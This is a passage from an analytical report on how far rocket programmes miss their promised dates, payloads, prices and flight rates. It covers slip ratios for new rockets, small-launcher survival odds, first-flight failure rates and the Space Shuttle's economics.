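For SLS, which had a long schedule, the choice of starting date changes the slip much more than the ratio of actual to planned time. President Obama signed a law in October 2010 that called for the rocket to be operational by the end of 2016. NASA unveiled the design in September 2011 and expected a test flight at the end of 2017. In August 2014 the agency made a formal commitment, or baseline, to launch no later than November 2018. SLS flew in November 2022. Measured from these three announcements, the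 slip falls from 71 months to 59 and then 48, but the ratio is 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9. NASA set the 2014 date with three more years of knowledge and meant it to be safe, but the work still took nearly twice as long as planned.

The same thing happened when other builders replaced their first dates. In August 2007, SpaceX planned to fly Falcon 9 for the first time in the fourth quarter of 2008, according to Via Satellite (2007). In September 2008, it planned to do so in the second quarter of 2009, according to Scientific American's *Private rocket achieves orbit, paving the way for cheaper citizen space travel*. Falcon 9 flew in June 2010. The ratio is 2.1 measured from the August 2007 plan and 2.3 from the September 2008 plan, no better than the 2.1 from the original announcement.

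In February 2021, Blue Origin rescheduled New Glenn's first launch to the fourth quarter of 2022. The Space Review's *Waiting is the hardest part* (2021) reports that the executive in charge called this a "high-probability schedule". The rocket flew 47 months after the announcement, instead of the 22 months the schedule allowed. These are cases where the revised date was missed too, and every late rocket eventually gets a date it meets, as Falcon Heavy did ten days before it flew. They still suggest that a forecaster shouldn't expect less delay just because a builder has announced a more careful schedule.

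Small differences in how a target date is worded also change the ratio. New Space Economy gives Falcon 9 a ratio of 3.2, against 2.1 in the table of twelve. The site used a target of the first half of 2007, and a SpaceX schedule from March 2006 listed the first Falcon 9 launch for the second quarter of that year. The earliest report gave only the year, 2007.

### Ansar and Flyvbjerg's comparison of NASA and SpaceX

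A table of first flights can cover only a small number of rockets. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) has much more data. It compares 181 NASA missions flown between 1963 and 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021 to test whether projects built on a repeatable design do better than one-offs. SpaceX is treated as the example of repeatable design and NASA as the example of one-offs.

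The measured period began at either the final investment decision, when the organisation commits its money, or the signing of the contract, and it ended at the first successful launch. A 50% overrun on this measure equals a slip ratio of 1.5, but the period usually starts later than one measured from a public announcement.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with schedule data | 122 | 15 |
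| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Median schedule overrun | 34.8% | 28.8% |
| Share of missions that ran late | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |
| Average time taken | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Missions with cost data | 118 | 16 |
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |

NASA's averages are well above its medians because a few missions ran extremely late or over budget. The medians are a better guide to a typical mission, and the schedule medians differ by only six percentage points.

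Ansar and Flyvbjerg tested whether NASA's and SpaceX's schedule overruns differed and got a p-value of 0.48. If the two organizations were equally prone to overruns, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big in about 48% of samples. Ansar and Flyvbjerg conclude that SpaceX is as optimistic about its schedules as NASA, which is a bit stronger than the test supports. With 15 SpaceX missions, the test could easily miss a real difference, and they say it needs repeating with a larger sample.

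SpaceX was clearly faster in absolute time, taking about four years to NASA's seven (p < 0.0001). Some of that gap comes from what each organisation was making. The paper's example of a slow NASA mission is Mars Observer, a one-off scientific spacecraft with a 17-year planning and development cycle, whereas SpaceX sold launches and capsules. Ansar and Flyvbjerg could reply that building one-offs is the habit they are criticising, but an agency that wants instruments in orbit around Mars can't get them by buying a standard rocket.

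The cost figures need more caution because, as the paper warns, their baselines are unequal. NASA's overruns are measured from its estimate at the investment decision, whereas SpaceX's are measured from the price it bid when it won the contract, when there is usually less uncertainty. This probably biases the comparison in SpaceX's favour. The paper's main reply is that the gap is too large for this bias to explain. It also concludes that SpaceX could not have stayed solvent while charging a tenth of its real costs.

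That check is more reassuring about how cheap SpaceX is than about its overruns. Many of its contracts set a fixed price, so the company absorbs any extra cost. An average overrun of 1.1% means that customers paid about what they had agreed to pay, but the work may have cost SpaceX far more than it expected. SpaceX spent half a billion dollars of its own money on Falcon Heavy, which would hardly show up in a customer's bill.

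### Why one analysis finds 1.4 and another finds 3

Ansar and Flyvbjerg's average for SpaceX amounts to a slip ratio of 1.4. For new flight hardware, New Space Economy's analysis of SpaceX gives a median ratio of 3.1 and a median slip of about 35 months. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

New Space Economy measures delay from the first public announcement, which can come when a rocket is little more than a drawing. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measure it from a contract or investment decision, which often comes later, after engineers have found some of the problems. When a company announces first and commits later, Ansar and Flyvbjerg's figures leave out the early, over-optimistic part of the schedule. The order can also be reversed, as with Falcon 1, which SpaceX had started work on before it gave the public any date.

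The samples differ even more. New Space Economy's seven cases were the first launches of Falcon 1, Falcon 9, Falcon Heavy and Starship, the first flights of the cargo and crew versions of the Dragon capsule, and the first time SpaceX caught a returning Super Heavy booster with the launch tower. Ansar and Flyvbjerg used 15 missions but name only five systems that SpaceX had built by then, so at most five of the missions can have been the first flight of a new system. The rest must have used a rocket or capsule that had already flown, where much less can go wrong.

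The sources also use different endpoints. New Space Economy counts a first launch even if the rocket fails, while Ansar and Flyvbjerg count only a successful one. Their rule should produce longer overruns, but they appear to have misapplied it to Falcon 1. They date its first successful launch to March 2006, but that launch failed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Fails in SpaceX’s First Launch* reported, and the rocket first reached orbit in September 2008. If the wrong date is also in their data, the overrun for one of the 15 missions is 30 months too short.

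New Space Economy's figures also have faults. The site compiled them with the help of an AI model, and its comparison of SpaceX with other builders measures delays inconsistently. Crew Dragon and Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, were both due in 2017. Judging by the slips it lists, the site counted Crew Dragon's delay from the middle of that year and Starliner's from January, which adds half a year to Starliner's. It also counted from January for New Glenn, Vulcan and Ariane 6. It lists SLS's slip as 83 months, but the dates it gives are about 71 months apart. Correcting both errors would lower the other builders' median slip from 60 months to 54, which is still much longer than SpaceX's 35.

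The median ratio of 3.1 is fairly robust. New Space Economy gives Starship's first launch a ratio of 2.1, counting from 2020. Replacing that with the ratio of about 7 from Musk's 2019 talk raises the median only to 3.2, because one extreme value has little effect on a median.

How much delay to allow for depends on whether the rocket already works. A contracted flight on a working rocket is similar to Ansar and Flyvbjerg's missions, so adding a third to the promised time is a reasonable start. If the customer has only a founder's announcement of a rocket nobody has built, the allowance should be 90% or more.

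### Upgrades of rockets that already fly

Upgrades to working rockets usually slip by fewer months than new rockets do. SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and aimed to fly one again in 2016. It reflew one in March 2017, nine months late by New Space Economy's count. In early 2026 the company planned to fly the third version of Starship, which has new engines, for the first time in mid-March. It flew on May 22, two months late. Delta IV Heavy, the larger version of Delta IV, was due in 2003 and flew in December 2004. By the rule used for the table, it was 12 months late, about half the delay of the original Delta IV.

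The ratios look much less impressive. New Space Economy gives 2.4 for the booster's second flight and 1.9 for the new Starship, about the same as the table's median for entirely new rockets. Companies tend to promise upgrades shortly before they are due, which inflates the ratio, so these cases give no reason to double the wait for an upgrade due in four years. The Starship figure is also measured from the first target given in 2026, so it leaves out any earlier SpaceX dates.

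It can be hard to tell in advance whether a rocket should count as an upgrade or a new design. Delta IV Heavy and Falcon Heavy each joined three existing first stages side by side, but Delta IV Heavy was about a year late and Falcon Heavy about four. In 2011 most people would have called Falcon Heavy an upgrade, as Musk more or less did, but its structural redesign put it among the new rockets. A good test is to ask which parts will carry loads they have never carried in flight. In Falcon Heavy, those parts included the entire central core.

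### How much twelve rockets can tell anyone

If the twelve rockets were a random sample of all new rockets, each rocket's slip or ratio would have an even chance of being above or below the true median. The chance that two or fewer values were below it would be (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096, or 1.9%, and the chance that two or fewer were above it would be the same. The range from the third-lowest to the third-highest value would therefore contain the true median about 96% of the time. That range is 27 to 49 months for the slip and 1.6 to 2.6 for the ratio.

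New Space Economy reached a similar conclusion about its own figures by a different method. Its seven cases of new hardware and the booster's second flight have a median ratio of 2.75. It resampled these eight cases 20,000 times, and the median fell between 2.2 and 3.5 in 90% of the samples. The median stayed between 2.6 and 2.8 when it moved its less certain announcement dates six months earlier or later.

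Both ranges describe the middle of the group, and a single rocket can fall far outside them. Without the best and worst of the twelve, the slips still range from 17 to 50 months and the ratios from 1.4 to 4.0. At those ratios, a rocket promised within four years would take from under six years to sixteen, though the sixteen-year figure depends on Falcon 1, which was promised within nine months.

The twelve rockets aren't independent random draws either. Four are SpaceX's. Vulcan and New Glenn both use Blue Origin's BE-4 engine, and in January 2022 both were still waiting for flight-ready engines. The late engine therefore accounts for part of the delay in two rows, and the table contains somewhat less information than twelve independent rockets would provide.

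SpaceX still stands out, because its four rockets have the four highest slip ratios of the twelve. If the builder made no difference, that would happen about once in 495 tries. Electron overtakes Falcon 9 if year-only targets are taken to mean the middle of the year, but SpaceX's high ranking is unlikely to be luck even then. The sample can't show how much of SpaceX's high ratios comes from its habit of announcing very short schedules and how much from anything else about the company. Among the other builders, only Rocket Lab promised a first flight within two years, and its Electron has the highest ratio of the other eight rockets, at 2.0.

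All twelve rockets eventually flew. Including rockets whose builders gave up or ran out of money would raise the median delay above 39 months.

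## Counting the rockets that never fly or fail first

In April 2016 Vector, an American start-up, announced that its small rocket would begin commercial launches in 2018. It signed launch contracts worth about $160 million, then filed for bankruptcy in December 2019 without launching anything to orbit, according to Astralytical. The table of twelve rockets leaves out ventures like Vector, so a customer choosing an unbuilt rocket also needs to know how likely it is to fly at all and how likely its first flight is to succeed.

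### Surveys of small launchers

Small rockets offer the best evidence on this because so many companies have tried to build one. Carlos Niederstrasser, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, has surveyed them since 2015. He finds projects through websites, social media, news reports, conference papers and tips, but doesn't put questions to the companies. According to SpaceQ, a project qualified for the 2021 edition if it aimed to build a complete rocket that carries up to 1,000 kg to low Earth orbit and sell launches on the open market, and had shown some activity in the previous two years. Niederstrasser does not judge whether the engineering or the business could work, according to SpaceNews.

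Niederstrasser sorts the projects into five classes. An operational rocket has made a successful first flight and has more flights planned. Active projects meet the entry rules, while those on the watch list are paper studies or have published too little. A project becomes "unknown" after two or three years with no news, and "defunct" when its builder cancels it or disbands.

The latest edition appears to be from August 2022. It tracked 166 rockets, up from 31 in 2015. Kulu (2025), in *Small Launchers*, found no later edition. Kulu runs NewSpace Index, a database of space companies, and publishes a census with similar classes.

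| Status | Niederstrasser, August 2022 | Kulu, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 11 | 17 |
| Retired after at least one orbital attempt | Not listed separately | 20 |
| In development | 49 | 67 |
| Concept, or too little information | 47 | 20 |
| Dormant, unknown, defunct or cancelled | 59 | 92 |
| Total | 166 | 216 |

The 2022 figures for rockets in development and on the watch list come from SpaceQ (2022), and subtracting them from the total leaves 59. New Space Economy's *Small Launch Vehicles Market Survey 2022* gives 47 in development, which would leave 61. Both remainders are consistent with the 2021 edition. Klotz's *Small-Satellite Launcher Head Count Climbs To 164* reports that 46 projects in that edition were effectively defunct and nine had an unknown status.

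The two columns can't be compared line by line. Kulu includes rockets that can lift up to 1,500 kg to an orbit 700 km up. He calls a rocket operational once it has attempted to reach orbit, even if it failed, provided its next launches look likely to succeed. Niederstrasser requires a success, but one of the 11 rockets he counted was Rocket 3.3, which Astra had discontinued a week before he presented the survey.

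### A rough base rate for reaching orbit

In Kulu's census, 37 of the 216 projects had attempted an orbital launch, or 17% (Kulu gives about 16%). At least seven of the 37 had failed on every attempt, so at most 30 projects, or 14%, had reached orbit. That share is too low as a forecast for a new project because 87 of the projects were still in development or at the concept stage. It could reach 54% if all 87 succeeded, but that is very unlikely. Excluding those 87 gives at most 30 of 129, or 23%.

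Even 23% overstates a start-up's chance of reaching orbit. Roughly 20 of the 37 rockets that attempted orbit came from government agencies, state-owned companies or large aerospace firms. The other 17 came from start-ups, and ten of those reached orbit. Start-ups probably also account for most of the 92 abandoned or dormant projects. If they account for all of them, ten of 109 start-up rockets reached orbit, or 9%. If they account for four-fifths, the share is 11%. About one in ten is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a small rocket that a start-up has just announced.

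Many of the 92 never had much more than a website, so a well-funded company has better odds. According to Kulu, nearly every company with an operational rocket, or close to having one, had raised at least $100 million. The lowest known figure for a commercial company is about $73 million, which China's Galactic Energy had raised when it first attempted orbit. Funding is useful for screening companies, but investors also give more money to those already close to launching, so it partly reflects progress that a forecaster could observe directly.

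Contracts and a near launch date are weak evidence that a rocket will fly on time. In August 2022 SpaceQ named seven companies from Niederstrasser's survey that had contracts and intended to launch to orbit within 24 months. None did. Isar Aerospace of Germany and Gilmour Space of Australia each made a first attempt in 2025 and lost its rocket within about half a minute of liftoff. Seven companies picked by a journalist are a small sample, but Kulu's 2023 census shows a similar pattern. It listed 56 first flights of small launchers planned for 2023 to 2025, and six had happened by August 2025.

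The surveys have gaps that affect the base rate. They omit companies that work in secret and failures that nobody noticed. Kulu usually lists one rocket per organisation, which leaves out some second designs. He also classes Stoke Space's Nova as "cancelled" because its payload had grown to 3,000 kg, outside his range, though the company is active.

The surveys are also poor at dating failures. Kulu's count of cancelled projects rose from 20 to 71 in two years, partly because he counted some long-silent projects as cancelled. Companies rarely announce that they have stopped, so the surveys can't show how long a typical project lasts before it is cancelled. They also don't cover rockets the size of Neutron or New Glenn, so the one-in-ten figure shouldn't be used for those.

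### How five ventures ended

| Company and rocket | First orbital attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vector, Vector-R | None | Bankrupt in December 2019 |
| Virgin Orbit, LauncherOne | May 2020 | Bankrupt in early 2023, after a failed launch in January and a search for new money |
| Astra, Rocket 3 | 2020 | Dropped in August 2022 in favour of the larger Rocket 4 |
| ABL Space Systems, RS1 | January 2023 | First launch failed and a second rocket was lost in ground testing; ABL turned to missiles in late 2024 |
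| Relativity Space, Terran 1 | 2023 | Failed to reach orbit; Relativity moved on to the larger Terran R |

Four of the five rockets flew, so a list of first flights would count them as delivered. LauncherOne is in the table of twelve, but a customer booked on it for late 2023 had no rocket. A forecast for a particular satellite therefore also depends on whether the rocket will still be in service when the satellite is ready. Kulu found that more than ten small launchers flew only one to three times before their builders retired them, let them lapse or moved to a larger rocket.

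The endings differ more for an investor. Astra and Relativity each gave up a rocket but stayed in business. Bankruptcy doesn't always end a project either. Firefly went through bankruptcy while developing its small rocket, Alpha, and has since flown it to orbit.

### Europe's small launchers in 2026

No European start-up had reached orbit by August 2026. The table compares the first-flight dates in Kulu's 2025 census with those given a year later in NewSpace Index's *Small Launch Vehicles & Timelines* (2026) and The Space Review.

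| Company and rocket | First flight, as listed in August 2025 | Position in July or August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace, Spectrum | Flew in March 2025 and failed | Second launch repeatedly delayed, no clear date |
| Rocket Factory Augsburg, RFA ONE | 2025 | August attempt postponed; expected by the end of 2026 |
| PLD Space, Miura 5 | 2026 | 2026 |
| MaiaSpace, Maia | 2026 | 2027 |
| Latitude, Zephyr | 2026 | 2027 |
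| HyImpulse, SL1 | 2026 | 2027 |
| Sirius Space Services, SIRIUS 1 | 2026 | 2027 |

Four of the five rockets due in 2026 had moved to 2027 within a year. Isar had been preparing its second launch since January, and one attempt in March stopped in the last seconds of the countdown. Rocket Factory Augsburg lost a first stage in a ground test of its engines in 2024. It planned to launch in 2026, but then found problems that required taking the rocket apart on the pad. OHB, its majority owner, still expected a launch that year.

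Isar originally planned to fly Spectrum in 2021. By the rule used for the table of twelve, its first flight was 39 months late, equal to the median delay. The flight lasted about 30 seconds.

### Keeping unfinished rockets in the calculation

Leaving out unfinished rockets like RFA ONE biases an estimate of the typical waiting time, because slow projects are the most likely to be unfinished. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, includes each unfinished project for as long as it has been observed.

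Here are eight invented rockets:

| Rocket | Years since announcement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Flew |
| B | 4 | Flew |
| C | 5 | In development |
| D | 6 | Flew |
| E | 7 | In development |
| F | 8 | Flew |
| G | 9 | In development |
| H | 10 | In development |

The data give the wait until first flight for rockets that flew and the time waited so far for the others, which are censored cases. The calculation takes the first flights in order of waiting time and, for each one, finds what share of the rockets waiting just before it were still waiting just after. Multiplying the shares up to a given wait gives the chance that a rocket is still unflown at that point.

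| Year | Waiting just before the flight | Share still waiting after it | Chance of being unflown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 7 | 6/7 | 75% |
| 6 | 5 | 4/5 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 2/3 | 40% |

Rocket C is counted among the waiting rockets in years 3 and 4. It drops out before year 6 because nobody knows yet whether it will fly by then, which is why the count falls from seven to five. The median wait is eight years, when the chance of being unflown first reaches 50% or less.

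Dropping the four unfinished rockets leaves waits of 3, 4, 6 and 8 years, with a median of 5. If every builder had promised a flight in three years, the median slip would appear to be two years, when the better estimate is five. Counting the unfinished rockets as flown on the day of the count gives a median wait of 6.5 years, which is also too short.

Rocket H has waited ten years, and the estimated chance of still being unflown has stopped falling at 40%, so these eight rockets aren't enough to estimate when three-quarters of such projects will have flown. The calculation also assumes that a censored rocket has the same prospects as the others that lasted as long. That assumption is reasonable if the rocket hasn't flown only because its builder announced it recently, but wrong if the project is quietly failing.

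The same calculation works for slips. By December 2026 Neutron was at least 24 months late and Eclipse at least 12. Adding both to the twelve rockets as censored cases raises the median slip from 39 months to 41. The change is small because neither has been overdue for long. A dozen rockets each five years overdue would raise the median much more.

Cancelled projects need different treatment. Suppose the builders of C and E had given up in years 5 and 7. By year 8, four rockets would have flown, two would have been cancelled and two would still be in development, so the chance of flying within eight years would be 50%. Treating the cancelled rockets as censored gives 60%, because it assumes that C and E would have gone on to fly at the same pace as the rest. The 60% is therefore an estimate of the chance of flying within eight years if no rocket were ever cancelled.

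The simplest remedy is to estimate separately the chance that the rocket ever flies and the waiting time if it does. If a rocket has a 20% chance of ever flying, and half of the rockets that fly do so within eight years, its chance of flying within eight years is 10%. For small launchers, the chance of ever flying matters more than the waiting time. Of the 129 projects in Kulu's census that had either attempted a launch or stopped, 92 (71%) never attempted one. Because most of the 129 never flew, there is no median wait for the whole group.

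### How often first flights fail

Rockets that reach the pad often fail on their first flight. In 2006 The Space Review counted the first orbital attempt of every rocket family since Sputnik. FAA figures in a flight safety handbook separate builders that had already put a rocket into orbit from those that hadn't. Seradata's *Analysis and Data* covers brand-new rockets but not modified ones. The last row of the table covers the six small launchers that first flew between 2023 and August 2025, all from new builders.

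| First flights counted | Period | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rocket family (The Space Review) | 1957–2006 | 21 of 48, and 2 partial successes |
| New builders (FAA) | 1980–2008 | 13 of 16 (81%) |
| Experienced builders (FAA) | 1980–2008 | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Brand-new rockets (Seradata) | Since 1990 | 50% |
| Brand-new rockets (Seradata) | Since 2000 | 3 of 10 |
| Small launchers from new builders (Kulu) | 2023–August 2025 | 5 of 6 |

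The builder's experience matters more than the period. The samples are small, so the true failure rate could be from about 54% to 96% for new builders and 13% to 51% for experienced ones, but these ranges don't overlap. Seradata read its figures since 2000 as a sign that new rockets were becoming more reliable. But ten flights are few, and Slingshot Aerospace's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, using a later count from the same database, puts the failure rate of first flights at 45%. The five failures in six since 2023 suggest that new builders, at least, have improved little.

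Even an experienced launch organization can fail with a new rocket. India's space agency had been launching satellites for decades when its small rocket, SSLV, first flew in 2022. The rocket mishandled a faulty sensor and left its satellites in an orbit so low that they were unusable.

The estimated failure rate for experienced builders also depends on which rockets count as new. In a study for NASA, *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) found 15 failures in 151 launches, or 10%. They counted the first two flights of each American rocket since 1980 whose builder already had at least five successes. They included modified versions of existing rockets, such as those with a new upper stage or different strap-on boosters, so the 10% suits an upgrade, and the FAA's 29% is the better guide to a new design.

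Cross and Vesely also estimated how the risk falls with each successful flight. For a hypothetical rocket with three main engines and two solid boosters, they put the chance of failure at 13.4% on the first flight, 7% after one success and 1.3% after ten, provided no flight has failed.

Engineers often expect better odds because they add up the failure rates of the individual parts. This inside view tends to miss design errors, faulty assembly and parts that interfere with one another. The FAA handbook gives the example of a new rocket for which such an analysis predicts a failure rate below 5%, while the record of new builders' first two flights implies about 75%. An insurer or satellite owner should start from the second number. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counted eight failures in 259 orbital attempts that year, about 3%, but most of those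 rockets had flown many times before.

### From a first flight to regular service

A first flight, even a successful one, can come long before a rocket is dependable. Rocket Lab's Electron and Virgin Orbit's LauncherOne each took eight months to fly again after a failed first launch. Falcon 1 first reached orbit 30 months after its first launch. By August 2026, Isar had gone 17 months without a second launch.

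Vulcan and New Glenn both reached orbit on their first flights and so count as successes in any table of first launches, yet both were out of service in August 2026. On Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, one of its solid boosters lost its nozzle about 35 seconds after liftoff. The rocket still completed the mission, according to The Space Review's *Gaining confidence in new launch vehicles*. Another booster malfunctioned in February 2026, and although Vulcan again completed its mission, it had not flown since. United Launch Alliance had given no date for its return, and Northrop Grumman, which makes the boosters, suggested that redesigned ones might not be ready until the end of the year. Vulcan can fly without boosters, but most of its booked missions need two or more.

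An explosion during an engine test on the pad grounded New Glenn in May 2026. Blue Origin traced it to a liquid oxygen valve in one of the rocket's BE-4 engines. The company had to fix the valve and rebuild the pad to meet its end-of-year target.

Vulcan uses the same engine, so the fault also complicated its return to flight. Customers who had booked both rockets to guard against a delay were less protected than they thought. One of them was Amazon, which was relying on the two rockets to launch a large part of its satellite internet network.

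Other recent groundings lasted most of a year. Japan's H3 failed in December 2025 and made its next operational launch in August 2026, after a test flight in June. Firefly's Alpha failed in April 2025, lost a booster in a ground test that September and flew again in March 2026. A forecast of when a satellite will reach orbit should therefore allow for a possible gap of eight to eleven months after the rocket's first flight, on top of any delay before it.

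## Checking promised payload, price and flight rate

A rocket in regular service may still lift less, cost more and fly less often than its builder promised. Promises about payload, price and flight rate are harder to check than a promised date, because each depends on the other two but builders tend to state them separately.

### One formula behind three promises

Let *F* be the builder's yearly fixed cost, which covers the factory, the launch pad and the staff. Each flight then adds an extra cost *m* for propellant, for the parts the rocket throws away and for refurbishing the rest. With *N* flights a year:

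cost per flight = *F*/*N* + *m*

Suppose *F* is $3 billion and *m* is $100 million. At 50 flights a year, each flight costs $60 million + $100 million = $160 million. At five flights a year, each costs $600 million + $100 million = $700 million. The table also uses a payload of 20,000 kg.

| Flights a year | Cost per flight | Cost per kg, full rocket | Cost per kg, half full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $700 million | $35,000 | $70,000 |
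| 10 | $400 million | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 25 | $220 million | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| 50 | $160 million | $8,000 | $16,000 |
| 100 | $130 million | $6,500 | $13,000 |

Flying less often than promised raises the cost per flight more than flying more often lowers it. A builder who plans for 50 flights and makes 100 spends 19% less per flight than planned, but one who makes only five spends more than four times the planned cost.

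A bigger payload lowers the cost per kilogram, but it also reduces the number of flights customers need. To launch 1,000 tonnes a year, a rocket that carries 20 tonnes must fly 50 times, and one that carries 100 tonnes must fly ten times. With the same costs as before, the larger rocket would cost $400 million a flight at ten flights a year, or $4,000 per kilogram. Its builder could advertise $1,600 per kilogram by dividing the $160 million cost at 50 flights a year by the 100-tonne payload, but 50 flights would carry 5,000 tonnes, five times what customers want to launch.

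The formula leaves out the cost of developing the rocket. If the builder has to recover that cost, it must spread it over every flight the rocket will ever make. A $10 billion development bill adds $100 million a flight over 100 flights, and $10 million over 1,000. A forecaster who hears a price per kilogram should ask how many flights a year and how full a rocket the price is based on, and whether it includes development.

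### How NASA justified the Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, is the best-documented failure of a price and flight-rate promise. NASA reused the solid boosters and the winged orbiter that carried the crew, but threw away a large propellant tank on each flight. In October 1969 George Mueller, who ran NASA's crewed programmes, set a goal of $20 to $50 per pound of payload, compared with about $1,000 on the Saturn V Moon rocket, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history of the programme.

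The economic case for the Shuttle depended on how often it would fly. In August 1969 the government's budget office compared it with continued use of Titan III, an existing rocket that could not be reused. The office estimated that the Shuttle would earn a 9% return on its development cost at 55 flights a year, but only 1.5% at 28. It wanted 10%, so NASA had a strong incentive to forecast as many flights as it could.

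NASA paid the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation close to the Air Force, to list future missions, and Mathematica, a consulting firm founded by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, to work out the Shuttle's economics. Aerospace asked NASA, the Air Force and the satellite company Comsat what they hoped to launch from 1978 to 1990. Their answers came to 736 Shuttle flights, or about 57 a year. Nobody had approved or paid for most of those missions, and some were almost 20 years away. Using that list and a cost of $4.6 million per flight, Mathematica reported in May 1971 that the Shuttle would pay for itself with 506 flights, or 39 a year.

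In Aerospace's own figures, the savings came from cheaper satellites, not cheaper launches. In undiscounted dollars and assuming all 736 flights, launching on the Shuttle would cost $18.3 billion including development, against $14.7 billion on existing rockets. The cost of the satellites was supposed to fall from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion. Because the Shuttle could carry heavy loads and visit satellites in orbit, engineers would be able to build satellites from standard parts and repair them when they failed. But the operators NASA consulted showed no interest in getting old satellites back, and Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, later said that a satellite at the end of its life "was, effectively, garbage".

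The budget office did not believe the mission list either. William Niskanen, who led its evaluation staff, said of NASA's projections, "They start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there." His colleague Donald Rice called the $4.6 million cost per flight absurd.

The office also refused to pay for the fully reusable Shuttle that Mathematica had studied. NASA turned to a design that was cheaper to develop but more expensive to fly. Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) assessed it for the agency in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*. They estimated that development, five orbiters, a space tug and two launch sites would cost $7.5 billion. They assumed 514 or 624 flights from 1979 to 1990, depending on which military missions they counted, and found that the Shuttle would break even at about 30 or 25 flights a year, respectively.

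Heiss and Morgenstern did state that their result depended on the United States continuing to launch uncrewed missions at about the rate of the 1960s. The country was already launching less by 1972, though the condition may have sounded cautious then because it assumed no growth. The United States made more than 70 orbital launches in 1966 and about 15 in 1980, the year before the Shuttle first flew. The number fell partly because the Air Force was replacing its many small reconnaissance satellites with a few large ones.

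### The auditors' check

In March 1972 NASA said publicly that the Shuttle would put payloads in orbit for about $160 per pound, compared with $900 to $5,600 on existing rockets. Senator Walter Mondale asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the estimates. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) is still a good model of how to analyze a launch price.

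NASA had calculated the Shuttle's cost per pound by dividing the cost of a flight by the maximum payload of 65,000 pounds. But the 581 flights in its plan would carry a total of 4.6 million pounds, or about 7,900 pounds each, 12% of a full load. NASA had also left out the $8.1 billion it would spend on developing and buying the system. Using the planned loads and including the $8.1 billion, GAO got $3,500 per pound. The same calculation gave $3,100 for existing rockets and $2,600 for a new family of expendable ones. By the time GAO finished, NASA had raised its plan from 581 flights to 779, which increased the estimated saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion.

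NASA objected that GAO's calculation would confuse people and had no place in a cost-benefit analysis. GAO agreed that cost per pound did not measure economic benefit, but pointed out that NASA had used its own $160 figure in a public statement about the economics. GAO also doubted that cost should be the main basis for the choice. It listed other questions, including whether the Shuttle had unique abilities. NASA believed it had some, such as bringing satellites back to Earth for repair.

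GAO also questioned NASA's assumptions about operations. NASA expected to need fewer people to launch the Shuttle than the much smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC required. It also assumed it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights, which GAO thought optimistic.

### What the Shuttle delivered

| | Promised in the early 1970s | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 48 | 4.5 on average, 1982–2010; nine in the best year |
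| Cost per flight (2010 dollars) | About $65 million for each extra flight | About $1.2 billion on average in operation; $1.5 billion with development |
| Cost per pound, full load (2010 dollars) | About $710 | About $18,500 |
| Payload | 65,000 pounds | Heaviest cargo about 50,000 pounds |
| Orbiters lost | At most one in 1,000 flights | Two in 135 flights |

The promised figures of 48 flights a year and about $15 million for each extra flight are from an interview that the policy analyst Roger Pielke gave to Michigan Public (2011) as the Shuttle programme ended. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) lists the yearly spending, which he had compiled for an article with Radford Byerly. From 1971 to 2010 the United States spent $192 billion on the Shuttle, in 2010 dollars, and flew it 131 times. The table uses Pielke's price index to convert the early promises into 2010 dollars.

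The Shuttle's low flight rate clearly explains most of the gap between the promised $65 million per flight and the actual $1.2 billion. NASA came fairly close on payload, and Pielke and Byerly had found in 1992 that the programme was only slightly over budget. From 1982 to 2010 it cost an average of $5.3 billion a year. If NASA had managed 48 flights a year for that money, each would have cost about $110 million. The true figure would have been higher, because every flight needed a new tank and a good deal of refurbishment, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

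Pielke's yearly figures show how much of the cost was fixed. NASA spent $5.6 billion in 1985 and flew the shuttle nine times. In 2004 it spent $5 billion and did not fly, although some of that money paid for safety changes after the loss of the orbiter Columbia the year before.

The low flight rate has two explanations, both partly right. One is that the Shuttle could not fly often. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) attributes the problem to the technology of the time, the Shuttle's size and design compromises that made it more complex, and reports that 35,000 people serviced and maintained the fleet. NASA was straining to make its nine flights in 1985, then lost Challenger in January 1986 and did not fly the Shuttle again for 32 months.

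The other explanation is that there was too little to launch. The evidence for this is less direct, because the Shuttle never flew often enough to run out of cargo. But the United States made about 15 launches a year before the Shuttle and had no obvious use for 48, and the cheap, repairable satellites that were meant to fill the gap did not appear. The Shuttle would therefore probably have missed its promised price even if it had met its engineering goals.

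Pielke and Byerly also made their own forecast, which shows how an outside view can err. In 1992 they used the Shuttle's first eight years of operation to predict the next 20. They were among its best-informed critics and had watched it miss its flight rate for a decade, but they still expected eight flights a year when the actual rate was 4.7. They also expected a yearly cost of $6.2 billion, and the actual cost was $4.7 billion. Because the two errors partly cancelled, their forecast of $800 million per flight was only 20% below the actual $1 billion.

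### Forecasting what there will be to launch

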